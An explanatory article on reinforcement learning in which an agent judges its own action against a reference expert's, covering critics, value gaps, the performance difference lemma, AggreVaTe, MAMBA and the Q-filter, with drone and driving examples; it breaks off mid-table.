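# Learned self-assessment in reinforcement learning: judging an agent's action against an expert's without executing the expert's

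## What does it mean for an agent to judge its own action against an expert's?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for what follows. Often an expert at the task already exists, such as the controller that keeps a chemical plant's tanks at the right level or the autopilot on a drone. Engineers can let the expert do some of the acting while the program learns, or they can use it only for comparison. In the second case, the program proposes an action, the expert supplies its own for the same situation, and the program learns a number for how far its proposal should be trusted. Only the program's action is carried out. Researchers have used many names for this idea, and none is standard.

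### States, actions and values

A small drone with four rotors has to fly through a series of waypoints. The program learning to fly it is the *agent*, and everything else, including the airframe and the wind, is the *environment*. Many times a second, the agent receives a *state* $s$, a description of the present situation (position, velocity, tilt, rates of rotation), and outputs an *action* $a$, here a thrust command for each motor. The environment returns a *reward* $r$, a single number, and the next state $s'$. Control engineers call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and they use costs in place of rewards, as Murphy notes in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

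The agent's *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to pick actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state. A stochastic policy gives a probability to every available action, and the agent draws its action from that distribution.

A reward scores one step, which can mislead. Bista (2026), in a textbook likewise called *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a drone that serves as a flying base station for mobile users. Hovering over a dense crowd earns a high reward now and runs the battery flat; a trip to the charging station costs reward now and saves the mission. The quantity to maximise is therefore the *discounted return*, the sum of all rewards from the present step $t$ onward, with later ones counting for less:

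$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner. The factor also sets a rough planning horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. At ten steps a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ gives a horizon of about two seconds.

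The *state value* $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if policy $\pi$ chooses every action. The *Q-value* is the expected return from $s$ if the first action is fixed, whether or not $\pi$ would choose it, and $\pi$ chooses all the others.

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over everything that could happen next, given chance and the policy's choices. The policy that chooses every action after the first is called the *continuation policy*, and a Q-value is only defined once this policy is specified. For example, a daring manoeuvre may have a high Q-value if a skilled pilot flies on from there, but a very low one if a novice does.

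Subtracting the state value from the Q-value gives the *advantage*:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

The advantage is the gain or loss from taking action $a$ once and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two commands with Q-values of 8 and 6. The state value is then 7, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities, so a positive advantage means only that an action is better than the policy's average. The action may still be poor by other standards, which is one reason to compare it with an expert's.

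The agent does not know these values and has to estimate them. Many current methods use two learned components. The survey *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) gives the standard description, in which the *actor* selects actions and the *critic* estimates their value. The critic, usually a neural network, is trained on past data, and its estimate for an action can differ from the true Q-value.

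### The reference expert

A *reference expert* is any controller, policy or person whose action in the current state one can ask for or observe. The expert need not be highly skilled. *Some Supervision Required* (Tai, Terry and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "oracle policy" and requires only that it act better than at random.

For the drone, the most familiar expert is a hand-tuned controller, usually a PID controller, which computes a correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. The expert can also be a human pilot whose earlier flights were recorded. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions, and that policy can also choose actions in new states. Or the expert may be an earlier policy, such as last month's version of the agent or one that learned an easier form of the task. Tai and colleagues mostly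 used earlier policies, but for a task in which a quadrotor flies to waypoints they used a PID controller that only partly solved the task.

*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) describes the typical industrial expert as "competent but suboptimal". Engineers tune it on a simplified model that differs from the real machine. On one of the paper's benchmark tasks, regulating liquid levels in four connected tanks, the expert earned 98 per cent of the return that a learner reached without any expert, but only about 49 per cent of the maximum that the reward scale allows. A controller can therefore be nearly as good as the available alternatives and still fall far short of the theoretical maximum, though perhaps no controller can reach that maximum.

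In another of their tasks, a simulated aircraft has to follow a circular path, and the expert is a PID controller that is structurally inadequate for the job. Even this poor expert helped, since a learner with no expert ended at a return of −6,099, while four of the five expert-guided methods finished above 9,200 out of a possible 10,000. The fifth reached only 3,211 because it had to stay close to the expert. It could only add a bounded correction to the expert's command, and overcoming the expert's faults required a larger correction than the bound allowed.

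Disagreement with the expert therefore doesn't prove that the agent is wrong. The expert may be wrong instead, and this becomes more likely as the agent improves. In *Pretraining Deep Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Algorithms With Expert Demonstrations* (2018), an expert is a policy that performs better than the current one, explicitly not the optimal policy, so a controller can stop being an expert during training. It can also stop being one in some states while remaining one in others. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) considers agents that have several experts and follow whichever is best in the current state. To handle states where every expert does worse than the learner, the paper adds the learner's own policy to the candidates.

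The agent and the expert may also choose different actions that are both fine. On an empty road, a car can speed up a little, slow down a little or drift slightly to one side without changing how the journey ends. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, argue that most states in most tasks are like this, and that the choice of action matters greatly only in a few. Counting how often the agent and expert differ would mix these harmless cases with the serious ones, but comparing the values of their actions can in principle distinguish them.

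### Whose command reaches the motors

Experts can enter the learning process in quite different ways, and the differences decide what data the agent collects.

Some methods execute the expert's action at every step. In residual reinforcement learning, the bounded-correction method from the aircraft task, the motors receive the expert's command plus the agent's correction.

Other methods execute the expert's action only some of the time. In jump-start reinforcement learning, the expert controls the start of each training run and the agent then takes over, earlier and earlier as training goes on. In imitation bootstrapped reinforcement learning, the critic rates both proposed actions and the one with the higher rating is executed. Tai and colleagues' algorithm executes the expert's action during training whenever the estimated improvement, including an allowance for the critic's uncertainty,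 passes a threshold, but they turn this override off when they evaluate the finished agent.

In a *query-only comparison*, the agent obtains the expert's action and compares it with its own, but never executes the expert's action. Costa and Botelho (2014) describe an early case in *Learning by Observation of Agent Software Images*. They gave software agents a readable record of their actions and the conditions under which they took them, so that an apprentice program could study an expert program without the expert's involvement. The apprentice proposed its own action for the conditions the expert had faced and checked whether the two actions matched. It also measured its confidence in its knowledge and used two thresholds to switch between observing experts and performing the task. Matching is a crude standard because an apprentice that proposed a better action than the expert's would fail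 the check.

Sometimes an expert's action cannot be executed because only recordings of the expert exist. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method for this situation. The agent executes its own action, a search through the recordings finds the expert states closest to the agent's current one, and the matching stretch of expert behaviour is stored in memory with the agent's own experience. The recorded state only approximates the agent's state, so the comparison is no better than the match.

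Another reason is that the expert and the learner may have different bodies. *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space* (2019) gives the example of an expert that can move in four directions on a grid and a learner that can move in eight. The expert needs 18 moves to cross a ten-by-ten grid from corner to corner, but the learner can do it in 9 by moving diagonally, so the expert's best route is a bad one for the learner. If instead the expert had an actuator that the learner lacks, the learner could not execute the commands for it at all, and even comparing their actions would require some translation between the two sets.

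An expert may also be too slow to act in real time. A controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step, or a person who has to think, may not answer before the next motor command is due, but the answer can still be compared with the agent's action after landing.

The remaining reason is that an agent trained only to reproduce the expert's choices stops improving at about the expert's level. Berthelot and colleagues make this point about DAgger, a well-known method that trains a learner to copy the expert's actions in the states the learner visits. The 2019 work on differing action sets also reduces the reward for imitation as the learner's success rate rises, on the grounds that supervision can become harmful at some point in training.

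### What the drone stores

Now let the drone carry both programs. The agent's commands go to the motors. The conventional autopilot receives the same sensor readings and computes its own command in parallel, with its output disconnected. Each time step leaves one record:

| Entry | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | Position, velocity, tilt, rates of rotation | Sensors |
| $z$ | The autopilot's accumulated error | Autopilot |
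| $a$ | Four motor commands, carried out | Agent |
| $a^E$ | Four motor commands, not carried out | Autopilot |
| $r$ | Reward for this step | Environment |
| $s'$ | State one step later | Sensors |

Apart from $z$, this is the record that the algorithm of Tai and colleagues stores: state, action, reward, next state and expert action. Because of the override, their $a$ is sometimes the expert's own command, which it never is in the drone example.

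The entry $z$ is the expert's internal state, which is easy to overlook. A PID controller's output depends on the error it has accumulated, so the same position and speed can produce different commands at different times. Berthelot and colleagues give this internal state to both actor and critic. When they removed it from their method on the aircraft task, where the expert did some of the flying, the method lost about 70 per cent of its return. An autopilot whose output is disconnected may also keep summing an error that its commands cannot reduce. The designer has to decide when to freeze or reset that sum, or the expert's command will drift away from what the autopilot would do if it were in control.

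The agent observes the reward and next state only for $a$, so it has to estimate what would have happened under $a^E$. The estimate also has to be precise. Suppose the reward is −0.1 at every step and 100 on reaching a waypoint, as in the quadrotor task of Tai and colleagues, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the agent's command leads to the waypoint after 50 steps, its return is about 56.6. If the autopilot's command, with the same continuation policy, would have led there after 51 steps, its return is about 55.9. The *value gap*, the critic's value for the agent's action minus its value for the expert's, should then be about 0.7, and an error of just over one per cent in either estimate could reverse its sign.

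### Trust signals, human trust and decisiveness

A *trust signal* is a computed or learned number that indicates how far to rely on the agent's proposed action relative to the expert's. It applies to one proposal in one state, so the drone might have a high trust signal in level flight and a low one two seconds later in a gust. Only a test can show whether the signal is calibrated, meaning, for example, that proposals rated 0.9 turn out right nine times in ten.

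In robotics, "trust" has an older use, for a person's attitude towards a machine. People who trust a robot too little interfere with it needlessly, and people who trust it too much leave it alone in situations it cannot handle. Huang and colleagues studied this with 72 participants and the video game Pong. Most participants saw a few situations that a computer player supposedly treated as critical, along with its moves. Their ratings of the player fell sharply if one of the moves was plainly wrong. The ratings did not fall significantly if the set lacked a situation that the player should have recognised as critical, though such a player would probably miss the ball there. Almost half of those who had seen only correct play still chose to take control in a critical situation. Human trust depends on what people happen to see and how they interpret it, so an operator's belief in a trust signal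 may not match the signal's accuracy.

A number that is easier to mistake for a trust signal comes from the agent's own policy. If a stochastic policy puts nearly all its probability on one action, it is tempting to read this as confidence that the action is good. The usual measure is the entropy of the action distribution,

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s),$$

which is zero when one action has all the probability and largest when all actions are equally likely. Low entropy shows that the agent is decided. It carries no information about the expert's action, and a policy can be thoroughly decided in favour of a mistake. Entropy also depends on how the engineers set up the training. Many algorithms pay the agent a bonus for acting randomly where the choice makes little difference to the return, and the size of that bonus affects how sharp the distribution becomes.

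Huang and colleagues compared two ways to find the states where the choice of action matters. One was the policy's entropy, and the other was the critic's Q-value for the best action minus its average Q-value over all actions. The critic's measure was more reliable in practice, partly because policies can collect the bonus for randomness by exploiting quirks of the environment. When commands are clipped, for example, every command above a motor's limit produces the same full thrust, so a policy can spread its probability over many such commands and have high entropy while always doing the same thing. But a wide spread of Q-values shows only that a good choice matters a lot in that state, and the agent may still have picked a bad one. A drone trained only in still air can put 99 per cent of its probability on a single command in a crosswind, where a wrong command means a crash. Its entropy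 will be low and its Q-values may be far apart, but we can't tell from either measure whether the autopilot's command would have been better.

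## How can a critic value an action that nobody took?

To judge whether the autopilot's command would have been better in the crosswind, the drone needs to compare the value of that command with the value of the one it carried out in the same state. A critic can produce both values because it accepts any state and any action as input. But the drone's experience provides direct evidence only about the command it carried out.

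### Learning a value one step at a time

Most critics learn by *temporal-difference learning*. The method relies on a relation between successive Q-values. The return from now on equals the present reward plus the discounted return from the next step on, so

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, Q_\pi(s',a')\right],$$

where $a'$ is the action that the continuation policy $\pi$ picks in the next state $s'$. An accurate critic satisfies this equation everywhere. An inaccurate one does not, and each step of experience gives an estimate of how far off it is. Suppose the critic currently rates the drone's command at 56, with a discount factor of 0.99.

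1. The drone carries out the command $a$ in state $s$ and records the reward, −0.1, and the next state $s'$.
2. The continuation policy picks an action $a'$ for $s'$, and the critic rates that action at, say, 57.5.
3. The reward plus the discounted rating gives a *target* of −0.1 + 0.99 × 57.5, or about 56.8.
4. The target exceeds the old estimate by about 0.8, which is the *temporal-difference error*. The critic moves its estimate a small part of the way towards the target. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate rises from 56 to about 56.08.

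With $\alpha$ for the step size, the whole update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

A neural network has no single entry to overwrite, so training adjusts its weights to make the squared error small across many stored steps.

The alternative, Monte Carlo learning, is to wait until the flight ends and add up the rewards received. Temporal-difference learning doesn't require waiting, but its target contains another of the critic's own estimates, so an error in the estimate for $s'$ becomes an error in the estimate for $s$. Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping, and Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* lists forgetting about it among the method's practical pitfalls.

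The continuation policy only has to select $a'$, and nobody has to carry it out, so the drone's log can train a critic for a policy that never flew the drone. Somebody must have carried out $a$, however, because the update uses the reward and the next state that followed it.

### Where the expert's number comes from

Nobody carried out the autopilot's command $a^E$, so no update corrects its value directly. The critic could, for example, be a table with a row for every state and a column for every action. If the entry for the autopilot's command starts at 0, it stays at 0 however long the drone flies, while the entry for the drone's own command climbs to 56. The value gap is then 56 only because the autopilot's entry started at 0.

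A neural network uses the same weights to value every action, so correcting the value of one action also shifts the values of similar ones. This generalisation is often useful. If the autopilot commands one per cent more thrust than the drone used, the value of the drone's command is a good guide to the value of the autopilot's. But if the autopilot commands a hard roll that the drone has never tried at that speed, the network still outputs a value, though no flight data supports it.

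The evidence is better if someone has already taken the expert's action, or one close to it, in a similar state. The agent may have tried it while exploring, or the autopilot may have flown the drone last year and left logs with rewards and next states. *Coverage* is the extent to which the training data include the states and actions that the critic has to rate. Estimating a value gap requires coverage of both the agent's action and the expert's. Expert logs also cover only the states that the expert reached. If the autopilot never lets the drone tilt by 60 degrees, its logs don't show how it would recover from that tilt, which a learning agent may well reach.

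Price and Boutilier (2011), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, a paper that first appeared in 2003, examined both the benefit and the danger of relying on an expert's data. Their learner, the *observer*, watches an expert, the *mentor*, move through the same kind of environment. It sees which state follows which, but not the mentor's actions, and it knows its own reward $R(s)$ for every state. From these transitions it estimates $P_m(s' \mid s)$, the probability that the mentor moves from $s$ to $s'$. It then values each state as if it had one extra option, which is to do whatever the mentor does there:

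$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max\left\{\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'),\ \ \sum_{s'} P_m(s' \mid s)\,V(s')\right\}$$

The mentor's data are often denser than the observer's own, because a mentor makes the same choice each time it passes through a state, while a learner spreads its experience over many states and actions. In one experiment, the agents had to cross a 25-by-25 grid maze whose shortest solution took 133 steps. The observer had a reliable value function after about 20,000 steps, while a learner without a mentor needed about 200,000.

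Where the mentor never goes, however, $P_m$ remains whatever the observer assumed at the start, and the observer can't send the mentor there to find out. Price and Boutilier designed an experiment to exploit this weakness. On a ten-by-ten grid, the agent had to travel from the top-left corner to the bottom-right corner for a reward of 1. Islands worth 5 lay in between, with obstacles around them. Agents could move only north, south, east or west, so none could reach an island. But the observer began by assuming that the mentor might move to any of the eight neighbouring cells. The mentor therefore seemed able to enter an island from a cell diagonally next to it. Because the mentor walked around the outside of the obstacles, the observer never saw evidence against this assumption.

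Their remedy was a confidence test. The observer computes a value and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for its own best action and for the mentor's unknown action. It subtracts $c$ standard deviations from each value and relies on the source with the higher result. Because $\sigma$ shrinks as observations accumulate, a value based on little data is reduced a lot.

Price and Boutilier ran one observer with $c = 5$, one with $c = 0$ (which switches the test off), and a learner with no mentor. The observer without the test consistently got stuck near the islands. The observer with the test also formed false values, but they faded as it gained experience of its own moves, and it consistently escaped. Averaged over ten runs, it did only slightly worse than the learner with no mentor. The mentor wasn't at fault, since the observer had misjudged what the mentor's behaviour offered it in places where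 it had never seen the mentor act.

This was a deliberately extreme case on a grid of a hundred cells, where counting visits is easy. A drone is almost never in the same combination of speed, tilt and wind twice, so it needs another way to measure how much data supports a value.

The confidence test also doesn't help when the data are plentiful but describe an action the observer can't take. The observer can be correct and certain about where the mentor's action leads, yet still overrate the state where the mentor took it and return there repeatedly for a reward it cannot obtain. Price and Boutilier added a feasibility test for this case, in which the observer disregards the mentor's action once it is reasonably sure that the action differs from all of its own.

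### Who acts afterwards?

An agent can be in a similar position even if it has the same moves as the expert, because it may not be skilled enough to follow up on the expert's action. For example, suppose a self-driving car reaches a fork. The expert's action, turning onto a narrow bridge, is worth 10 if the expert drives from there and −5 if the agent does. The agent proposes the ordinary road, which is worth 4 whoever drives.

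| Action at the fork | Value if the agent continues | Value if the expert continues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's: the road | 4 | 4 |
| Expert's: the bridge | −5 | 10 |
| Value gap (agent's minus expert's) | +9 | −6 |

Whether the agent's action is better than the expert's therefore depends on the continuation policy, which is whoever drives after that action. If the agent drives the rest of the journey, the road is better by 9, and the agent should take it. If the expert drives the rest, the road is worse by 6, which is what the agent's choice gives up compared with letting the expert drive. Even a critic with perfect coverage and no errors would give opposite signs in these two cases, so a trust signal based on a value gap has no clear meaning until its designer states the continuation policy.

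Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe a similar situation as a limitation of their method, which values each action as if the expert takes over afterwards. In their example, a short road runs between two cliffs, a longer road is safe, and the expert takes the short one. Even if the learner can't represent any policy that stays on the short road, training still favours that road, because its value is calculated as if the expert were driving. The learner may then take the short road and fall off, though it could have learned to drive the safe one.

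Using the agent's own continuation has the opposite fault. Under it, the bridge is worth −5 for as long as the agent can't cross it, so an agent that chooses by this value has no reason to practise. Such an agent can miss a better route, as another of Price and Boutilier's experiments shows. Their maze had a shortcut lined with cells that sent the agent back to the start. Observers and unaided learners generally both found the long way round first. The observers, whose value estimates included the mentor's transitions, then found the shortcut and almost doubled the rate at which they reached the goal.

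The cliff road and the shortcut differ in whether the learner can acquire the expert's skill, which the designer may not know in advance. The value gap with the agent continuing at least changes as the agent improves. If the agent learns to cross the bridge as well as the expert, the bridge's value rises from −5 to 10 and the gap falls from +9 to −6. The gap with the expert continuing is −6 throughout.

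In temporal-difference learning, the choice of $a'$ in step 2 determines which of the two readings applies. The critic learns values for the agent's continuation if $a'$ is the action that the agent's policy picks in $s'$, and for the expert's continuation if $a'$ is the expert's action there. The autopilot computes a command at every step, so the drone's log contains both actions and the same flights can train both critics. The agent's critic has better evidence, because its targets mostly use actions close to those the drone carries out, at least while its policy changes slowly. Every target for the expert's critic contains the value of a command that the drone did not carry out, so poor coverage of the expert's commands affects all of its values, including those for the drone's own actions.

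### What it takes to claim that the agent is better overall

A single fork doesn't settle which of the two is the better driver. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result, now known as the *performance difference lemma*, that connects judgements of single actions to the difference in total return between two policies. Write $J(\pi)$ for the agent's expected return over a whole run, $J(\pi^E)$ for the expert's from the same starting states, and $Q_E$, $V_E$ and $A_E$ for the Q-value, state value and advantage with the expert as the continuation policy. Then

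$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^E) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A_E(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The average on the right is over the states the agent visits and the actions it takes there, but the advantages are the expert's.

A problem set from the University of Washington suggests a short proof. Let the agent act from the starting state $s_0$, and subtract the expert's value $V_E(s_0)$ from the return that the agent collects. At every later step, add the expert's value of the state and subtract it again, which changes nothing. After regrouping, this gives

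$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t - V_E(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[r_t + \gamma V_E(s_{t+1}) - V_E(s_t)\right].$$

This holds because the value of any state after the first, say $s_3$, appears with a plus sign in the bracket for step 2 and a minus sign in the bracket for step 3, both times multiplied by $\gamma^3$, so the two cancel. Of the value terms, only $-V_E(s_0)$ remains, since discounting reduces the term infinitely far in the future to zero. Averaged over what can happen after $s_t$ and $a_t$, $r_t + \gamma V_E(s_{t+1})$ is $Q_E(s_t,a_t)$ by definition, so each bracket becomes $Q_E(s_t,a_t) - V_E(s_t)$, which is $A_E(s_t,a_t)$. Averaging over starting states and the agent's choices then gives the lemma.

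Textbooks often write the right-hand side as $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average advantage over the agent's states, with later states weighted less. MIT's *Recitation 8 Handout* (2022) warns that some authors multiply all values by $1-\gamma$. Kakade and Langford do this, but their formula looks the same because both sides shrink by the same factor.

If the expert is deterministic, its state value is simply the Q-value of its own action, so

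$$A_E(s,a) = Q_E(s,a) - Q_E(s,a^E).$$

This is the value gap when the expert acts from then on. The agent's overall lead or deficit is the discounted sum of these gaps along its own path. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) gives a form that also covers stochastic policies, which weights each Q-value by the difference between the two policies' probabilities of taking that action. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) applies the lemma to a recommender system in which engineers change a single component. The existing system takes the expert's place, and the comparison uses its Q-values for the new and old actions in the states that the new system visits.

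The fork provides a simple check if we ignore discounting. The agent gives up 6 by taking the road. After that, the agent and the expert do equally well on the road, so later gaps add nothing. The total is −6, which equals the agent's return of 4 minus the expert's return of 10.

The gap of +9 also fits the lemma if the two drivers swap roles. The expert's return minus the agent's equals the sum of the *agent's* advantages along the *expert's* path. Turning onto the bridge has an advantage of −5 − 4 = −9 if the agent drives from there. Each good piece of steering on the bridge then raises the return the agent could expect, and these advantages add up to 15, the difference between −5 and the 10 that the expert earns. The total is −9 + 15 = 6, which matches the expert's 10 minus the agent's 4. But the agent never goes onto the bridge, so if it averages the gap over its own states, using its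 own continuation, it will count the +9, miss the 15, and wrongly conclude that it is the better driver.

Counting the states where the agent has the better action can mislead as well. Suppose the agent's action is better by 0.1 in 99 per cent of its states and worse by 20 in the remaining one per cent, again with the expert continuing. The average is 0.099 − 0.2, or about −0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the lemma's multiplier is 100, so the agent's return is about 10 below the expert's. The same multiplier applies to errors, so a critic that overstates the agent's lead by 0.05 in every state overstates its overall lead by 5.

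If the gap with the expert continuing is not negative in any state, the agent is at least as good as the expert from every starting point. Control engineers use this in a method called rollout. At each step, a program calculates how well each available action would turn out if an existing controller took over afterwards, and takes the best one. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the resulting policy always performs at least as well as the controller it started from. The guarantee holds only if the values are correct and the program can take the best action at every step. The agent at the fork could choose the bridge on this basis, but it would then have to keep finding good actions while crossing.

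### Letting the expert finish

Showing that the agent outperforms the expert overall therefore requires knowing the expert's advantages in the states the agent visits. The most direct way to measure an advantage is to let the agent drive to a state and take one action there, then hand control to the expert and record what happens. Kakade and Langford estimated Q-values in a similar way, stopping at a random time, trying a random action and then following the policy they wanted to evaluate.

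Ross and Bagnell built their imitation method, AggreVaTe, around the same procedure. In the first round, the expert performs the task, and the algorithm inserts an action at one random moment in each episode. In later rounds, the learner runs its current policy up to a random moment and tries an action, and the expert completes the episode. Each episode adds one training example: the state, the time, the action, and the total cost from there on. The learner then trains on all the examples so far to prefer actions that lead to low cost when the expert takes over afterward. Ross and Bagnell record costs because agreement with the expert can be a bad goal. For example, a learner that has driven a car off a cliff can easily agree with the expert, who would simply steer straight from then on.

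Ross and Bagnell also mention an earlier method, SEARN, in which the agent's current policy continues after the trial action, whereas in AggreVaTe the expert continues. They report that in practice, people who use SEARN usually let the expert continue too, as an approximation. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) treats AggreVaTe as roughly one step of policy improvement starting from the expert. The learner can outperform the expert if one of its available policies does better than the expert on the states visited in training.

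Handing over control gives an unbiased estimate of value, but for only one moment per episode. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, point out that training directly on such samples makes the learning signal noisier by a factor equal to the episode length. Their algorithm, MAMBA, uses the handovers to fit an estimate of $V_E$, the expert's value for each state. Ordinary runs by the agent are then enough to estimate advantages with $r + \gamma V_E(s') - V_E(s)$, although MAMBA itself uses fixed-length episodes and no discounting. This formula uses only what followed the agent's own action, so it requires neither the expert's action nor a separate value for it. But if the estimate of $V_E$ is poor, the advantages are biased.

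MAMBA also has a setting, $\lambda$, that gradually shifts the calculation from one continuation policy to the other. At $\lambda = 0$, the calculation assumes that the expert takes over immediately after the action, and at $\lambda = 1$, it assumes that the agent continues to the end. Both calculations subtract the expert's value of the current state, which is 10 at the fork. At $\lambda = 0$, the road scores −6 and the bridge scores 0, so the bridge is better. At $\lambda = 1$, the road still scores −6 but the bridge scores −15, so the road is better.

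Cheng and colleagues tested the setting on a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with one imperfect expert. At $\lambda = 0$, the learner improved faster than one without an expert and clearly overtook the expert, but levelled off below the best possible return. At 0.9 it reached a higher return, while 0.5 gave the worst results, so a compromise between the two continuations isn't necessarily safer. On three other tasks, adding weaker experts helped, but less so on the more complex ones. With more experts, MAMBA has to learn more value functions from the same number of episodes, so its estimates get worse. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* describes MAPS, a successor that needs fewer samples because it actively selects experts and states, whereas MAMBA picks both the expert and the moment of the handover at random.

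An agent that may only query the expert has no such episodes. Its designers could stage the handovers in a simulator, if they have one accurate enough in the states that matter. Otherwise they can use recordings of earlier expert runs, but those cover the states the expert visited, while the lemma averages over the states the agent visits. Kakade and Langford showed that if a new policy follows the old one except in a small random fraction $\alpha$ of its steps, averaging the advantages over the *old* policy's states gives nearly the right answer, with an error that grows roughly with the square of $\alpha$. An expert's flight logs can therefore support a judgement about an agent that still flies much like the expert, but they are a poor guide to one that flies very differently.

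## How is the comparison turned into a trust signal?

An algorithm that uses a value gap needs a rule for how large the gap must be to count and what to do if the critic is unsure. Researchers have written very different rules, and two of them can give opposite results for the same drone in the same state.

### The Q-filter

The simplest rule uses only the sign of the gap. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks, using 100 demonstrations recorded by people in virtual reality. The arm needed the demonstrations to get started because it earned a reward only for blocks in the right place, and random movements almost never grasp a block. But people occasionally dropped a block in the demonstrations, and in a related task, sliding a puck to a target, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations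 succeeded.

The arm's actor learned from two sources. One was the critic, which pushed it towards actions with higher Q-values. The other was an imitation loss, the squared distance between its own action and the demonstrator's in the same state. Used everywhere, the imitation loss would tie the actor to the demonstrator's mistakes. Nair and colleagues therefore counted it only where the critic rated the demonstrator's action higher:

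$$L = \sum_i \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i^E \rVert^2 \;\mathbb{1}\left[Q(s_i,a_i^E) > Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This rule, called the *Q-filter*, is a *gate*, meaning that it turns a trust signal into a choice. The actor imitates the demonstrator only if the value gap is negative. As the arm improves, more of the demonstrated actions fail this test, so imitation fades out without a fixed schedule.

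The evidence behind this comparison is the reverse of the drone's. The demonstrator carried out $a_i^E$, and the critic trains on the recorded reward and next state, but it has no data for the action the arm itself proposes in the demonstrator's state.

The critic's targets use the action that the actor would pick next, so the critic estimates each action's value assuming the arm follows its own policy afterward. A demonstrated action that helps only with a skilled follow-up can therefore fail the filter, just as the bridge would at the fork.

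The complete method stacked three blocks in 99 per cent of attempts. Copying the demonstrations without reinforcement learning succeeded in 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning without demonstrations never succeeded. Nair and colleagues also removed the filter, so that the actor learned to imitate every demonstrated action. With three blocks and five runs per method, the arm learned more slowly without the filter. With more blocks, the results were mixed, and there were only two runs per method for four and five blocks and one for six. They suggest one possible explanation, which is that the arm received a reward for each block placed in the longer tasks, so it relied less on the demonstrations and their faults did less harm.

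Removing imitation altogether did much more damage. The arm took about twice as long to learn with three blocks and never succeeded on the longer tasks. So the evidence for imitation is strong, but the evidence for filtering it comes mostly from one task. Both experiments measured how fast the arm learned, not how often the critic picked the better of the two actions.

Nair and colleagues also tried training the actor on the demonstrations before switching to reinforcement learning. The actor lost the skills it had copied in the first round of training, because it was following a critic that had not yet learned anything. The Q-filter depends on the same critic, so its early decisions are probably close to arbitrary.

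An older method, Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, trains the critic to assign the demonstrator's action a higher value than any other. Nair and colleagues object that this can prevent the agent from improving on the demonstrator. The training would also bias the critic's comparison of the two actions, because it would push the value gap in the expert's favour whatever the evidence.

### Near ties and margins

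The Q-filter treats a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 50. In the earlier waypoint example, an error of just over one per cent would be enough to turn imitation on or off. A critic's estimates shift by that much during training, so imitation in a given state may switch on and off repeatedly.

This is harmless if the two actions are similar, because the imitation loss is then small. It can matter if they are far apart but equally good. Suppose a mast stands in the drone's path. The agent passes it on the left and the autopilot on the right, and the critic rates the two commands almost equally. Whenever the gate opens, imitation pulls the agent's command to the right, toward the mast, and the critic's gradient pushes it back to the left. The policy may shift back and forth for a long time between two manoeuvres that would each work.

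One remedy is a margin $m$, so that the agent imitates only if

$$Q(s,a^E) - Q(s,a) > m.$$

With a positive margin, the agent imitates the expert only when the expert's lead exceeds the margin, while a negative margin keeps imitation going until the agent is clearly ahead. But the margin is in units of reward, so a value of 1 is large if Q-values are around 5 and negligible if they are around 500. Designers have to choose it for each task, and it may no longer be the right size as values grow during training. They can also replace the hard switch with a smooth curve, so that a small change in the gap makes only a small change in the weight on imitation.

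Neither remedy accounts for how much data supports the critic's estimates, so a gap of 1 has the same effect whether it is based on a thousand flights or none.

### Three rules for the same ratings

A *critic ensemble* is a group of critics trained in parallel, and designers use the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose three critics rate the drone's command and the autopilot's in one state:

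| Command | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's | 6 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Agent's | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

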